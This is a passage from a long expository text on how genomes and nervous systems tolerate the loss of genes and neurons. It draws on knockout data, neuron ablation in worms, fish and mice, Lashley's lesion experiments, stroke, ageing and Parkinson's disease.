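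Kim and colleagues may have found a milder example. People with damaging variants in both copies of *NLRP10*, a gene involved in inflammation, had viral pneumonia recorded more often, but people with one damaged copy showed no comparable increase. Few people have two damaged copies, so the association needs confirmation.

Losing a gene can also protect people from disease. HIV uses the protein made from *CCR5* to enter immune cells, so people without that protein are protected against it. Losing *caspase-12* increases resistance to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A health survey in a population where HIV or severe influenza is rare would be misleading about all these genes, just as growing yeast on glucose is misleading about the genes for using galactose.

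### Single-gene disease and the second copy

Some losses cause disease without any infection. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders, lists more than 6,000 single-gene disorders and traits with a known genetic cause, involving more than 4,000 genes. At least a fifth of human genes can therefore noticeably change a person's body or health on their own. Not all of these genes are essential to life. Kim and colleagues found 368 genes linked to recessive disease for which some adult volunteers had no apparent working copy.

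Most people carry a few faulty disease genes without knowing it. *Burden of Mendelian disorders in a large Middle Eastern biobank* reports an average of 52.3 rare disabling variants per genome, including 6.5 in genes it lists as causing single-gene disease. Usually the person also has a working copy of each affected gene, which is enough for normal function.

The pathway calculation described earlier offers an explanation for enzymes, but *SLC10A2*, which encodes a bile acid transporter rather than an enzyme, shows the same pattern. In Kim and colleagues' data, LDL cholesterol averaged 116 milligrams per decilitre in people with two working copies and 114 in those with one. Two people with no working copies had levels of 50 and 36. Someone who studied only carriers of one faulty copy would conclude that the gene has no effect on cholesterol.

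The protection a second copy of a gene provides is closer to redundancy than to distributed encoding, because both copies do the same job. A carrier still has one working copy, so their good health is weak evidence about how well the rest of the genome could compensate for the loss of both.

For some genes, half the usual amount of protein is too little, so one working copy is not enough. People with one faulty copy of *MC4R*, for example, often become obese, and those with two are usually affected more severely.

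A faulty copy can also do more harm than a missing one, if its protein interferes with the protein from the good copy. Suppose a protein works only in pairs, and a pair fails if either member is faulty. If one gene copy is missing, the cell makes half as much protein, but all its pairs work. If one copy instead makes a faulty protein that still joins pairs, only a quarter of the pairs work. For a protein that works in groups of four, only one group in 16 works.

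A mutant protein can interfere without pairing with the normal one. The protein IκBα blocks an immune signal until the cell marks the protein for destruction. Pfisterer and colleagues describe a mutation in one copy of its gene that removes a site needed for this marking. Because the altered IκBα is not destroyed, it keeps blocking the signal and causes an immune deficiency, even though the other copy of the gene makes a normal protein.

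A severe single-gene disease does not prove that the body needs the gene. The prion protein is an extreme case. Mice that lack it have no obvious defects, but a change to just one of its amino acids can make it clump together and destroy the brain.

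## Killing or silencing neurons in animals

Geneticists can delete the same gene from every mouse in a laboratory, but they can't remove the same cortical neuron from two mice, because neurons in a mouse's cortex have no individual identities. Biologists can remove the same neuron from different animals in some smaller species. The adult hermaphrodite of the worm *C. elegans* has exactly 302 neurons, and biologists can recognise each one by its position. *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons* describes the usual way to kill one, which is to focus a laser on its nucleus. This destroys the cell and leaves its neighbours intact.

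### Worms that live without most of their neurons

Researchers know something about what most of the worm's 118 types of neurons do. *Caenorhabditis elegans behavioral genetics* (Avery, 2010) names only one type, CAN, as essential in the laboratory. Worms without it wither and fail to grow. By comparison, about a quarter of the worm's genes are essential. The average neuron type has two or three members, so killing a whole type is a harsher test than killing one neuron.

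The main reason is that laboratory worms have little need for behaviour. Hermaphrodites fertilise themselves, so they don't have to find a mate, and they live surrounded by food. If a worm cannot lay its eggs, they hatch inside it, eat it and escape. Even worms almost totally paralysed by mutations in *unc-18* feed and reproduce slowly. Avery notes that similar mutations in other animals are almost always lethal. Most of the worm's neurons are therefore dispensable in the same sense as yeast's genes for using galactose, because the animal can live without their function.

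Some single neurons are critical for particular behaviours. The worm feeds with its pharynx, a muscular tube that pumps and, in a separate motion, sends a wave of contraction along its narrow middle section, the isthmus. Avery and Horvitz (1989), in *Pharyngeal pumping continues after laser killing of the pharyngeal nervous system*, found that a single neuron, M4, was necessary and sufficient for the wave. Pumping was much harder to stop. Worms without the MC neurons no longer adjusted their pumping normally when they met food, but they still pumped well enough to eat. None of the 12 remaining neuron types was necessary either.

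Biologists at first thought M4 was also essential to life. Worms without it lack the wave on any diet, but Avery and colleagues later found that they survive and reproduce if the bacteria they eat are small enough.

Another neuron, M1, is critical for spitting, which worms do when exposed to ultraviolet light. *An hourglass circuit motif transforms a motor program* reports that worms completely lost this response when researchers killed M1 with either a laser or a gene that makes the cell destroy itself.

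### The neuron behind a fish's fastest escapes

Fish have a pair of giant neurons called Mauthner cells, one on each side of the brain. Each cell's axon, the long fibre that carries its output, crosses to the other side of the body and runs down the spinal cord. A single pulse makes the muscles on that side contract almost simultaneously, which bends the fish into a C shape at the start of an escape.

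Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain forever abolishes an essential behavior*, found that most earlier experimenters who removed the Mauthner cell had checked that the cell body was gone but had not checked the axon, which can outlive it. They used this to explain why, in a series of experiments listed in *The archerfish predictive C-start*, fish thought to lack the cell still made some escapes that were just as fast. Many biologists had concluded from such results that smaller, related neurons could do the cell's job.

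Hecker's team destroyed the cell bodies in zebrafish larvae with a laser, then repeatedly tested the larvae's escapes as the axons decayed. As long as the first stretch of the axon survived, the larvae could still escape quickly, though they responded to the stimulus less often. Once that stretch was gone, every escape was slow. The stretch took at least 20 hours longer to decay in some larvae than in others, and the fast escapes disappeared when it did, not at a fixed time after the laser treatment.

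Some larvae lost only one of their two Mauthner cells, so each fish could serve as its own control. Escapes that used the remaining cell were as fast and as frequent as those of untreated siblings, while escapes that would have used the missing cell were slower and rarer. The difference persisted in adults five months later, so the fish had not compensated for the loss.

The team also tested whether the slower escapes affected survival. They put four larvae without Mauthner cells and four with them into a tank with a hungry damselfly nymph, a natural predator, and repeated this with 11 groups. After seven hours, the nymphs had eaten significantly more larvae without the cells than with them. Killing two neurons in the cerebellum instead made no detectable difference.

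The Mauthner cell is therefore critical for the fastest escapes on one side, but other neurons can trigger slower ones. *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* describes four fish that lost both Mauthner cells and then had their spinal cords crushed. They regained startle responses 61 to 253 days later. The crush should have cut off any surviving Mauthner axons from the body, so other neurons must have been responsible. The earlier experiments were misleading because, as in some RNA interference screens, the removal was incomplete, and the function that remained could be mistaken for the work of a backup.

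### One rhythm from many different circuits

The circuit that drives the pyloric rhythm in the crustacean stomach also consists of a few identifiable neurons. According to *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, the pacemaker is one neuron called AB, which is electrically coupled to two called PD. These three inhibit one LP neuron and five to eight PY neurons, which fire when the inhibition wears off. LP in turn inhibits the PD neurons.

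The two computer models mentioned earlier, which Prinz, Bucher and Marder published in 2004, have very different channels and synapses but nearly the same rhythm. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the delay before LP fires is proportional to the strength of the inhibition it receives, divided by the strength of the channels that make it recover. A circuit with inhibition of 6 and recovery channels of 3 then has the same delay as one with inhibition of 2 and recovery channels of 1, which is an example of degeneracy at the level of whole circuits.

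Circuits that behave alike may differ in what they can withstand. Among crustaceans with the same rhythm at one temperature, some can keep the rhythm when warmed while others lose it. A drug that blocks one type of channel may disrupt a circuit that relies on that channel but have no effect on one that hardly uses it. If the drug weakened the rhythm by 60 per cent in half the animals and not at all in the others, the average effect would be 30 per cent, even though no animal showed an effect of that size.

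*Brain's Best Kept Secret* suggests that a circuit that stopped making one channel might keep its rhythm by changing its other channels. This would be compensation, but even if several combinations of channels work, a damaged circuit may not be able to get from one to another. Adjusting the channels also could not replace the circuit's only LP neuron if that neuron died.

### Killing 34 neurons in the mouse cortex

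Mammals have so many neurons that losing any one seems unlikely to matter. Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, tested the effect of losing a few dozen from the mouse auditory cortex, which processes sound. They played the mice 34 short sounds, ten times each, and recorded about a thousand neurons per animal under a microscope, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active. Only 10 to 14 per cent of the neurons in a typical image responded to any of the sounds.

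The response to each sound can be written as a list of numbers, one for each neuron. Noda's team calculated the correlation between the lists for each pair of sounds and called the resulting table a representational map. A high correlation means that two sounds produce similar patterns of activity. Earlier experiments had found that the map helps predict which sounds mice will treat as alike.

Even in undamaged mice, the responses of single neurons changed over several days, a process known as representational drift. Some neurons stopped responding to sounds, others started, and many changed which sounds they responded to most strongly. A program trained to identify sounds from one day's activity did worse on recordings from later days. But the map barely changed, because the relations between the patterns stayed much the same even as the neurons in each pattern changed. Drift is evidence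 that the map does not depend permanently on any particular neuron, since one that contributes strongly one week may contribute nothing the next.

The team then used a laser to kill neurons that responded strongly to sound in ten mice, an average of 34 per mouse. These were about 3 per cent of all the neurons the team had imaged, but between a fifth and a third of those that responded to sound. In another ten mice, the team killed a similar number of neurons that did not respond to sound.

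The map was weaker the day after the responsive cells died, but it returned to its original level within three days of the operation. Killing unresponsive cells had little effect on it. Both groups had about the same number of cells killed in the same way, so general laser damage is unlikely to have caused the weakening.

The team had left the dead neurons out of the analysis throughout, including from the recordings made before the operation. The disturbance was therefore in the surviving cells, which responded less reliably and to a narrower range of sounds. The averaging model described earlier does not predict this, because it treats neurons as independent. If a quarter of them died, the error of the average would grow by about 15 per cent, but the survivors would respond as before. In the cortex, neurons drive one another, so killing some can disrupt the rest.

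Recovery came mainly from neurons that had not responded to sound before the operation. Some of them began to respond, often to the same sounds as the strongly responding cells had beforehand. Pairs of them also increasingly responded to similar sounds. Most of the increase in response strength occurred within about 200 micrometres of a dead cell. Meanwhile, some previously responsive neurons stopped responding, so the share of responsive neurons hardly changed.

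The evidence suggests that a more active process repaired the map, rather than ordinary drift doing so by chance. Neurons joined and left the responsive group faster than before, and the increase in shared preferences did not occur in the other mice. The recovery disappeared when Noda and colleagues shuffled neurons between animals and locations in the data, which kept each cell's responses but broke up the local groups. The neurons therefore seem to have adjusted together. It is not known how the cortex could detect that its map had changed, or what would make it stop adjusting.

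In a third experiment, the team killed mostly sound-responsive inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other cells. The map took longer to recover, more than five days, because the remaining neurons kept responding unreliably. About a tenth of the neurons in this part of the cortex were inhibitory, so the type of neuron lost can matter as much as the number.

Noda and colleagues conclude that the map is stable because the cortex continually repairs it, not because it is redundant. This seriously challenges Premise 3, since a map that was robust only because it was spread over many neurons should not have needed three days to recover. But the cortex could repair the map only because it had other neurons to recruit, so spare capacity was still necessary. The mice were listening passively, and the team did not test whether they heard any worse while the map was disturbed. The original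 loss may have been too small to affect their behaviour.

### Silencing one hemisphere

A larger disturbance can also leave behaviour mostly intact if another part of the brain has the same information. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used optogenetics, a technique for controlling genetically modified cells with light, to silence neurons that are active while a mouse prepares a movement. When they silenced these neurons in one hemisphere, the planning activity quickly returned to the state it would otherwise have reached, but when they silenced them in both, the information about the coming movement did not return.

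Li's team also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain the plan on its own. The two sides therefore hold redundant copies of the plan, and an intact side can restore the other's copy through these fibres.

Redundant copies are not always enough, however. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded both hemispheres while mice performed a similar task. Each mouse felt the position of a pole with its whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds and licked left or right to report the position. The mice normally chose correctly 83.9 per cent of the time, but only 77.3 per cent when the team briefly silenced one hemisphere. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the mice lost about a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

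Individual mice varied widely around this average. In some, each hemisphere kept the plan while the other was silenced, and the silenced side recovered well. In others, silencing the left hemisphere also destroyed the plan in the right, and neither side recovered. Both groups normally had the plan in both hemispheres, but in the second group the right hemisphere depended on the left.

The team traced part of this dependence to the task. The mice had used their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. Whether one hemisphere can cover for the other therefore depends partly on what the animal has learned, as well as on how much information the two hemispheres share.

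The recovery can also go wrong. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes experiments in which a burst of light disturbed the planning activity, which then either returned to the original choice or switched to the opposite one. A Hopfield network can similarly settle on the wrong stored pattern if the starting pattern is too badly damaged. Such a system is robust but does not degrade gracefully, because it corrects small disturbances completely, but a slightly larger one can produce an entirely different movement.

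### Influential neurons and selective neurons

Other experiments suggest that single cortical neurons can matter more than these results imply. In 2008, Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond to a weak electrical current in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They then made one neuron fire a rapid series of pulses. On average, this produced an extra response in about 5 per cent of trials, although the effect varied greatly between neurons.

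Noda and colleagues cite similar work as evidence that patterns of brain activity are not inherently robust. But making a neuron fire can have a much larger effect than removing it. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire once a second, and a rat responds to their total activity. Making one neuron fire 50 times a second adds 49 to the total, an increase of nearly 5 per cent. Killing that neuron instead subtracts one, or 0.1 per cent, so the rat might notice the stimulation but not the loss.

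The same problem affects research on insects. *When confronted, a single neuron helps a fruit fly change course* (innovations report) describes a pair of brain neurons that makes a fly move backwards. To find out whether the fly needs that pair, researchers would have to silence it and see whether other neurons could still trigger the movement. Avery and Horvitz could call M4 both necessary and sufficient because they tested the wave with M4 missing and with other neurons missing.

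Some neurons in the human brain are so selective that they seem irreplaceable. In 2005, Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other people. Another responded to both pictures of Halle Berry and her written name. Researchers call these neurons concept cells because they respond to a person or thing in many forms.

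A selective neuron need not be critical, as in the earlier example of fifty face neurons, and more than one neuron probably responds to Aniston. Suppose that the region contained a billion neurons and that each familiar person had exactly one. If researchers recorded from 100 neurons and showed the patient pictures of 100 people, they would have about one chance in 100,000 of finding a neuron that responded to any of them. Finding such cells in a small sample therefore suggests that many neurons respond to each person. Researchers also test only a limited set of pictures, so a cell that responds to one person in the set may also respond to people outside it.

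Concept cells are still evidence against the most extreme form of distributed encoding, in which every neuron helps to represent everything. If a million of a region's billion neurons respond to a particular face, only 0.1 per cent of them help to represent it.

### When sudden silencing does more harm than destruction

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that briefly silencing part of a rat's or zebra finch's brain can do more harm than permanently destroying that part.

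The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work by the same laboratory had shown that rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex, an area that helps to control movement. But when Otchy's team injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into a small part of it, the rats performed badly. The team later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later the rat performed the skill as well as before. Briefly stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill, so an abrupt change in activity could impair performance even without silencing any cells.

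In finches, a brain region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which controls the timing of song. After Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain, the birds did not sing for two days, but their songs were close to normal when they resumed. When the team instead silenced Nif with the drug muscimol, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds.

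In other finches, the team destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. HVC activity dropped immediately, and some of the first songs after the operation were badly degraded. Both the song and the overall pattern of activity recovered over the next few days. Only four of the 11 birds had lost enough of Nif to be included in the main analysis, but across all 11, birds with more damage to Nif had larger changes in HVC.

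To explain the recovery, the researchers modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Small losses of reliability have large effects in a chain. If each of 100 links works 99.9 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of songs reach the end, but if each works 98 per cent of the time, only 13 per cent do. In the model, losing the input from Nif left many neurons too weakly excited to fire. These neurons then gradually became easier to excite, returning towards their usual level of activity, and the chain worked again. This process is called homeostatic regulation. As the model predicted, the birds' songs were at first slower and more likely to stop early.

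Otchy and colleagues conclude that Nif's role in adult song is "permissive": HVC normally needs input from Nif to stay active enough to produce song, but the input does not contain the song. An "instructive" area would instead provide information that the rest of the system lacks. On this view, suddenly silencing an area can make it seem more important than it is, because the silencing disrupts other areas that could work without that area once they had adjusted.

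The finches recovered their original songs after two days without singing, and the rats also recovered their skill without practice. The older view, that destroying an area makes it seem less important than it is because the animal has time to learn another way to perform the task, is therefore less able to explain these cases. But the recovery was still a form of compensation, since HVC had to adjust to the missing input. Nif may still contribute to a normal song even though a finch can eventually sing without it.

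Other neuroscientists were more cautious. Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Reardon (2015) in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that the brain works on several timescales, so any one kind of manipulation may reveal only part of what an area does. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues point out that both silencing and destroying an area give ambiguous results, because silencing can affect behaviour indirectly through other areas, and recovery after destruction can leave it unclear whether the area was ever directly involved.

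Sudden and long-term manipulations also had different effects in worms, but the interpretation is different. Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta (2021), in *Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network*, studied how hunger changes the way worms respond to temperature. Experiments using sudden manipulations had identified several neurons as necessary for this change, but worms in which the same neurons were silenced long-term still showed it. Yeon and colleagues attribute this to degeneracy, meaning that other parts of the circuit took over the function of the silenced neurons. In the finches, by contrast, HVC seems to have resumed the function it had before the manipulation.

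Silencing a second group of neurons could help distinguish these explanations, much as deleting a second gene can reveal that it backs up the first. If the original circuit has readjusted, there may be no substitute group.

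## Brain lesions, ageing and neurodegeneration

Noda and colleagues killed a few dozen neurons in each mouse. In the 1920s, the American psychologist Karl Lashley destroyed as much as half of a rat's cortex to find out where the brain stores what an animal has learned.

### Lashley's maze experiments

Lashley opened the skulls of anaesthetised rats and burned away part of the cortex, usually in matching places on both sides. After testing each of these rats, he sliced its brain, traced the damage onto a standard diagram and measured it as a share of the cortex's surface. *Thompson, Lashley, and Spearman* (Crinella, 1993) outlines the learning experiment in Lashley's 1929 book, *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence*. Of the 50 rats operated on, 31 died, and Lashley compared the other 19 with 16 normal rats.

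The rats with larger lesions made more errors when learning mazes, especially the harder ones. The correlation between lesion size and errors was 0.30 in the maze with one blind alley, 0.65 with three and 0.86 with eight. The position of the lesion seemed to make little difference.

In another experiment, the rats learned a maze before the operation. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, quotes Lashley's finding that no rat missing less than 10 per cent of its cortex showed a significant loss of the maze habit, and that serious loss was rare below 15 per cent.

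Lashley drew two principles from these results. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of intact parts of the brain to carry out functions lost with other parts. Mass action means that performance falls in proportion to the amount of tissue destroyed, regardless of its location. In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930), he called memory "a property of the total mass of tissue." He did not claim this of every ability; a rat's ability to see patterns, for instance, depended on a particular area and was unrelated to the size of the lesion.

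Nineteen rats were too few to show the shape of the decline, so Lashley and Wiley, in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, repeated the work with 127 operated rats and 60 normal ones. They trained nearly all of these rats in the same maze with eight blind alleys, though 47 of the operated rats had still not mastered it after 100 trials:

| Cortex destroyed | Average errors during training |
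|---|---|
| none | 33 |
| under 10% | 53 |
| 10–19% | 143 |
| 20–29% | 293 |
| 30–39% | 449 |
| 40–49% | 964 |

The last row is the least reliable, because few rats had lesions that large. Lashley and Wiley fitted a curve in which errors double with roughly every further 10 per cent of cortex lost. Errors therefore grew faster than in proportion to the damage, but Lashley and Wiley found no threshold at which performance suddenly collapsed, so on average the rats' learning seems to have degraded gracefully.

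Individual rats did not follow the average closely. One that had lost 19.9 per cent of its cortex made 468 errors in this maze, while another that had lost 21.3 per cent made 9. Average errors can rise smoothly with lesion size even if every rat fails abruptly, as long as the rats fail at different lesion sizes. Each rat had only one final lesion size, so the experiment could not show how performance declines as a single brain loses more tissue.

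### Is it the amount of cortex or the number of senses?

A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or hearing. The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a larger lesion might do more harm because it damages more of these senses. Suppose a rat uses all four senses equally and each has its own quarter of the cortex. Destroying any quarter removes one sense and does the same harm, so the quarters look equipotential. Destroying half the cortex removes two senses and does more harm, which looks like mass action. A completely localised brain would therefore produce both of Lashley's results.

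Lashley replied that depriving a rat of a sense, for example by blinding it, slowed its learning much less than destroying the part of the cortex that served that sense. In 1943 he reported that rats blinded before they learned a maze still lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex, so the visual cortex must have been doing something besides seeing. This defeats the simplest version of the objection, but different areas could still be doing different jobs that are not purely sensory.

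Later work supports that possibility. When Thomas reanalysed the 1929 retention data by location, five rats with lesions of only 9.7 to 11 per cent had made significantly more errors after the operation than before it. All five had lesions towards the back of the cortex, in the parietal and occipital regions. Four rats with larger lesions that mostly spared those regions showed no significant change. These groups were tiny, so *The effects of lesions in the frontal or posterior association cortex* (Thomas and Weir, 1975) tested the idea directly with 22 new rats in a copy of Lashley's maze. Small lesions in the parietal cortex or the middle of the frontal cortex impaired the rats' memory of the maze, while lesions at the frontal pole did no more harm than a sham operation.

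Equipotentiality therefore fails even for rats in mazes, which was the best case for it. Mass action still roughly describes the results, but it may have a different cause from the one Lashley proposed. Crinella describes experiments in which Robert Thompson destroyed one of 49 brain sites in each of several hundred young rats and gave them a battery of tests. Mazes relied on more groups of structures than simple discriminations did. A large lesion is more likely to hit a necessary structure when a task relies on more of them, so it would tend to impair complex tasks more even if every structure had a fixed function. Thompson also found that rats needed eight structures for every task, all of them beneath the cortex, where Lashley had tried not to cut.

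The evidence for Lashley's link between task complexity and the effect of a lesion is mixed. Lashley and Wiley also trained separate groups of rats in mazes with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys, all built to the same plan. Both normal and operated rats made about five and a half times as many errors in the longest maze as in the shortest, so extra blind alleys alone did not put the operated rats at a greater relative disadvantage. Lashley and Wiley left open whether tasks that differed in more than length would. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* reports that using light to silence parts of the cortex while mice ran through a virtual maze harmed performance more in complex tasks than in a simple one. Mice that had first learned a complex task needed these areas even for the simple one. The same lesion could therefore have different effects in two animals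 with different histories, which may partly explain why Lashley's rats varied so much.

His broader conclusion, that no single spot in the cortex holds a memory, also has modern support. The review *Mapping memory at scale* credits him with early evidence for it. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports that activating one group of a mouse's memory cells with light also activates related groups in other regions. This can make a mouse recall an experience, but less strongly than a natural reminder does. We would expect weaker recall if each region held part of the memory, but it might also occur because artificial stimulation imitates natural activity poorly.

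### Small strokes and missing hemispheres

Lashley admitted in a 1933 letter to the primatologist Robert Yerkes that he sometimes generalised too freely from rats (quoted in Liggieri, 2026, *The Influence of “Background Theories”*). Damage to human brains shows why caution was necessary.

A stroke kills brain tissue by blocking or bursting a blood vessel. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could say little except "tan" and whose brain had a lesion in the left frontal lobe. A smaller stroke can do more harm in the pons, a part of the brainstem about 2.5 centimetres long. Nearly all the fibres that carry movement signals from the cortex to the face and body pass through the front of the pons. Someone who loses these fibres on both sides may be fully conscious but unable to speak or to move anything except the eyes, a condition called locked-in syndrome.

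Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere of the brain in children with severe epilepsy. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had undergone this operation as children. All six had good language skills, and the networks in their remaining hemisphere were organised much as they are in other people. However, patients permanently lose half of their field of vision and usually the fine control of one hand. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) found that people with one hemisphere recognised words and faces with an average accuracy above 80 per cent, but did significantly worse than people with two.

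Losing a cubic centimetre or two of the pons is far worse for speech and movement than losing a hemisphere, so the amount of tissue lost does not decide the outcome.

### Location, age and speed

The pons is a bottleneck, like the single vote-counter in von Neumann's machines. The cortex may prepare a movement in many places at once, but the command has no adequate route to the muscles except through the pons. Removing one hemisphere leaves the other hemisphere's route open.

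The hand area of the motor cortex is also hard to replace. Moreau-Debord, Serrano and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex*, injected a silencing drug into this area in two monkeys that had learned to pick food pellets out of a slot. After half an hour the monkeys were clumsy with the affected hand, and after three hours they could not do the task with it. The deficit was gone the next day, when the drug had worn off.

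The effects of brain damage depend on age because the functions of different areas are not yet fixed in a young brain. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* recounts that Lashley's mentor, Shepherd Franz, was impressed by children who acquired normal language despite extensive damage to the left hemisphere, including the usual language areas. Adults with similar damage generally have severe and lasting trouble with language. *Looking at nerves, seeing the mind* reports that the Chinese psychologist Yu-Chuan Tsang removed half the cortex from infant rats in the 1930s, and that his results supported the view that such damage is far less serious in infancy than in adulthood.

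This recovery is more specific than equipotentiality would suggest. A 2022 study by Newport and colleagues examined young people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke around birth. Their language was good, and it had developed in the right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual left-hemisphere ones. These particular areas could substitute for the lost ones if the loss came early enough. Children who have a hemisphere removed may have another advantage because the diseased hemisphere has often worked badly for years, and the healthy one may have taken over some of its functions before the operation.

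Slow damage gives even an adult brain time to adjust. Some brain tumours grow by only a few millimetres a year, and surgeons can often remove one from a language area without lasting loss of speech. A stroke in the same place might leave the patient unable to talk. In animals, several small lesions made weeks apart often do less harm than a single lesion of the same total size. This may have affected Lashley's results, because he made his largest lesions in two stages.

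A sudden injury also disturbs areas that it does not destroy. Moreau-Debord and colleagues recorded from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, before and after they silenced the hand area. Within half an hour, premotor neurons in both hemispheres had changed their firing, including during movements of the unaffected hand. Some symptoms on the first day after a stroke may therefore come from living tissue that has lost its usual input, as in the finches whose songs deteriorated after the loss of Nif.

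### How many neurons normal ageing removes

Ageing causes the slowest losses. Pakkenberg and Gundersen's counts of 94 Danish brains suggest that people lose about 10 per cent of their neocortical neurons between the ages of 20 and 90. Someone who starts with 21 billion would lose about 80,000 a day, or about one a second. If the cortex worked by simple averaging, this loss would increase its errors by only 5 per cent.

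Even 10 per cent may overstate the loss of neurons, because Pakkenberg and Gundersen compared old people with young people born decades later, and the older group could have had fewer neurons from the start. The difference between the groups is also small compared with the twofold range between individuals, which helps explain why other researchers have found no significant loss.

In 1996, Gómez-Isla and colleagues counted neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. They found no decline between the ages of 60 and 90 in people with normal cognition. People with the mildest detectable Alzheimer's disease had already lost about a third of these neurons, and about 60 per cent of those in one layer. The memory problems of early Alzheimer's are poor evidence about how well a brain tolerates losing the same number of neurons evenly across the brain,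 because the disease concentrates its damage in a region that memory depends on.

### Parkinson's disease and the hidden loss

Parkinson's disease is the best-known case of a brain that seems to work normally while it loses a large share of one type of neuron. These neurons are in the substantia nigra, one of the eight structures that Thompson's rats needed for every task. Their fibres run to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps start and control movement, and release the chemical dopamine there from a vast number of terminals. As the loss continues, movement becomes slow and stiff, often with a tremor.

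Textbooks long stated that the symptoms of Parkinson's disease appear after the loss of 50 to 70 per cent of the dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra and about 80 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum. In 1991, Fearnley and Lees estimated that 48 per cent of the neurons were gone at onset in the part of the substantia nigra they examined, and 68 per cent in its worst-affected region. Cheng, Ulane and Burke reviewed the evidence in 2010 and estimated that about 30 per cent of the neurons are lost by onset, compared with healthy people of the same age, along with 50 to 60 per cent of their terminals in the striatum.

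The estimates differ partly because normal ageing also removes these neurons, at 4.7 per cent per decade in Fearnley and Lees's data. A 60-year-old patient will seem to have lost more when compared with a 20-year-old than with another 60-year-old. The terminals probably matter more than the cell bodies, because they release the dopamine and seem to disappear first.

How can someone lose half of these terminals and still move normally? Part of the answer may need no adjustment by the brain at all. Terminals release dopamine, but they also take it back up. If half of them die, release and removal both fall by half, and the average level of dopamine hardly changes. Suppose that some other process also removes dopamine, at 5 per cent of the rate of a full set of terminals. If a share *n* of the terminals survives, the dopamine level is proportional to

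*n* / (*n* + 0.05).

| Terminals left | Dopamine level, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 5% | 53% |

In the model, losing the first half of the terminals lowers the dopamine level by 5 per cent, while going from 10 to 5 per cent of the terminals lowers it by 17 percentage points. The model is too simple to predict when symptoms begin, partly because it ignores the gaps that open up between surviving terminals. But Bergstrom and Garris found in 2003 that rats with partial damage to these neurons did maintain nearly normal dopamine levels in the way the model describes.

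Other changes are compensation in the stricter sense. The surviving neurons can make and release more dopamine, and cells in the striatum can become more sensitive to it. It is uncertain how much these changes help before symptoms appear. Bezard, Gross and Brotchie argued in 2003 that such changes came too late to explain the symptom-free period in monkeys given a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. They suggested that circuits further along the pathway adjust instead.

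Whatever the mechanism, the result is delayed failure rather than graceful degradation, much as in the imaginary threshold network of 100 parts. A doctor can tell little about the damage from a patient's performance until most of the spare capacity is gone. Snyder, Stricker and Zigmond showed this in 1985 with rats that had lost much of their dopamine. The rats seemed normal, but under stress they developed movement problems that healthy rats did not.

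Patients usually get worse gradually, over years. Postuma and colleagues followed people with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's and estimated in 2012 that slight changes in the voice and face begin nearly ten years before diagnosis. More sensitive tests would make the decline look more gradual still. But once a patient has symptoms, little reserve remains. Kordower and colleagues found in 2013 that the dopamine terminals in one major part of the striatum were almost all gone by about four years after diagnosis.

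No single dopamine neuron is critical to movement, even at the moment when symptoms begin, but the population as a whole is.

### Why patients are difficult evidence

Lashley chose where to damage his rats' brains, but where a stroke causes damage depends on the arteries. Two neighbouring regions that share an artery tend to die together. If only one of them is necessary for speech, patients who cannot speak will usually have damage in both, and researchers may attribute speech to the wrong one. Mah and colleagues used brain scans from 581 stroke patients to show in 2014 that this pattern of damage can systematically shift the apparent location of a function.

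Hospital patients are also not a random sample, because people whose strokes cause no obvious symptoms have no reason to see a doctor. In 2007, Vermeer and colleagues reviewed studies that scanned older people in the general population and found that between 8 and 28 per cent had had such a "silent" stroke. Hospital records leave out most of these people, which makes small lesions seem more harmful than they are.

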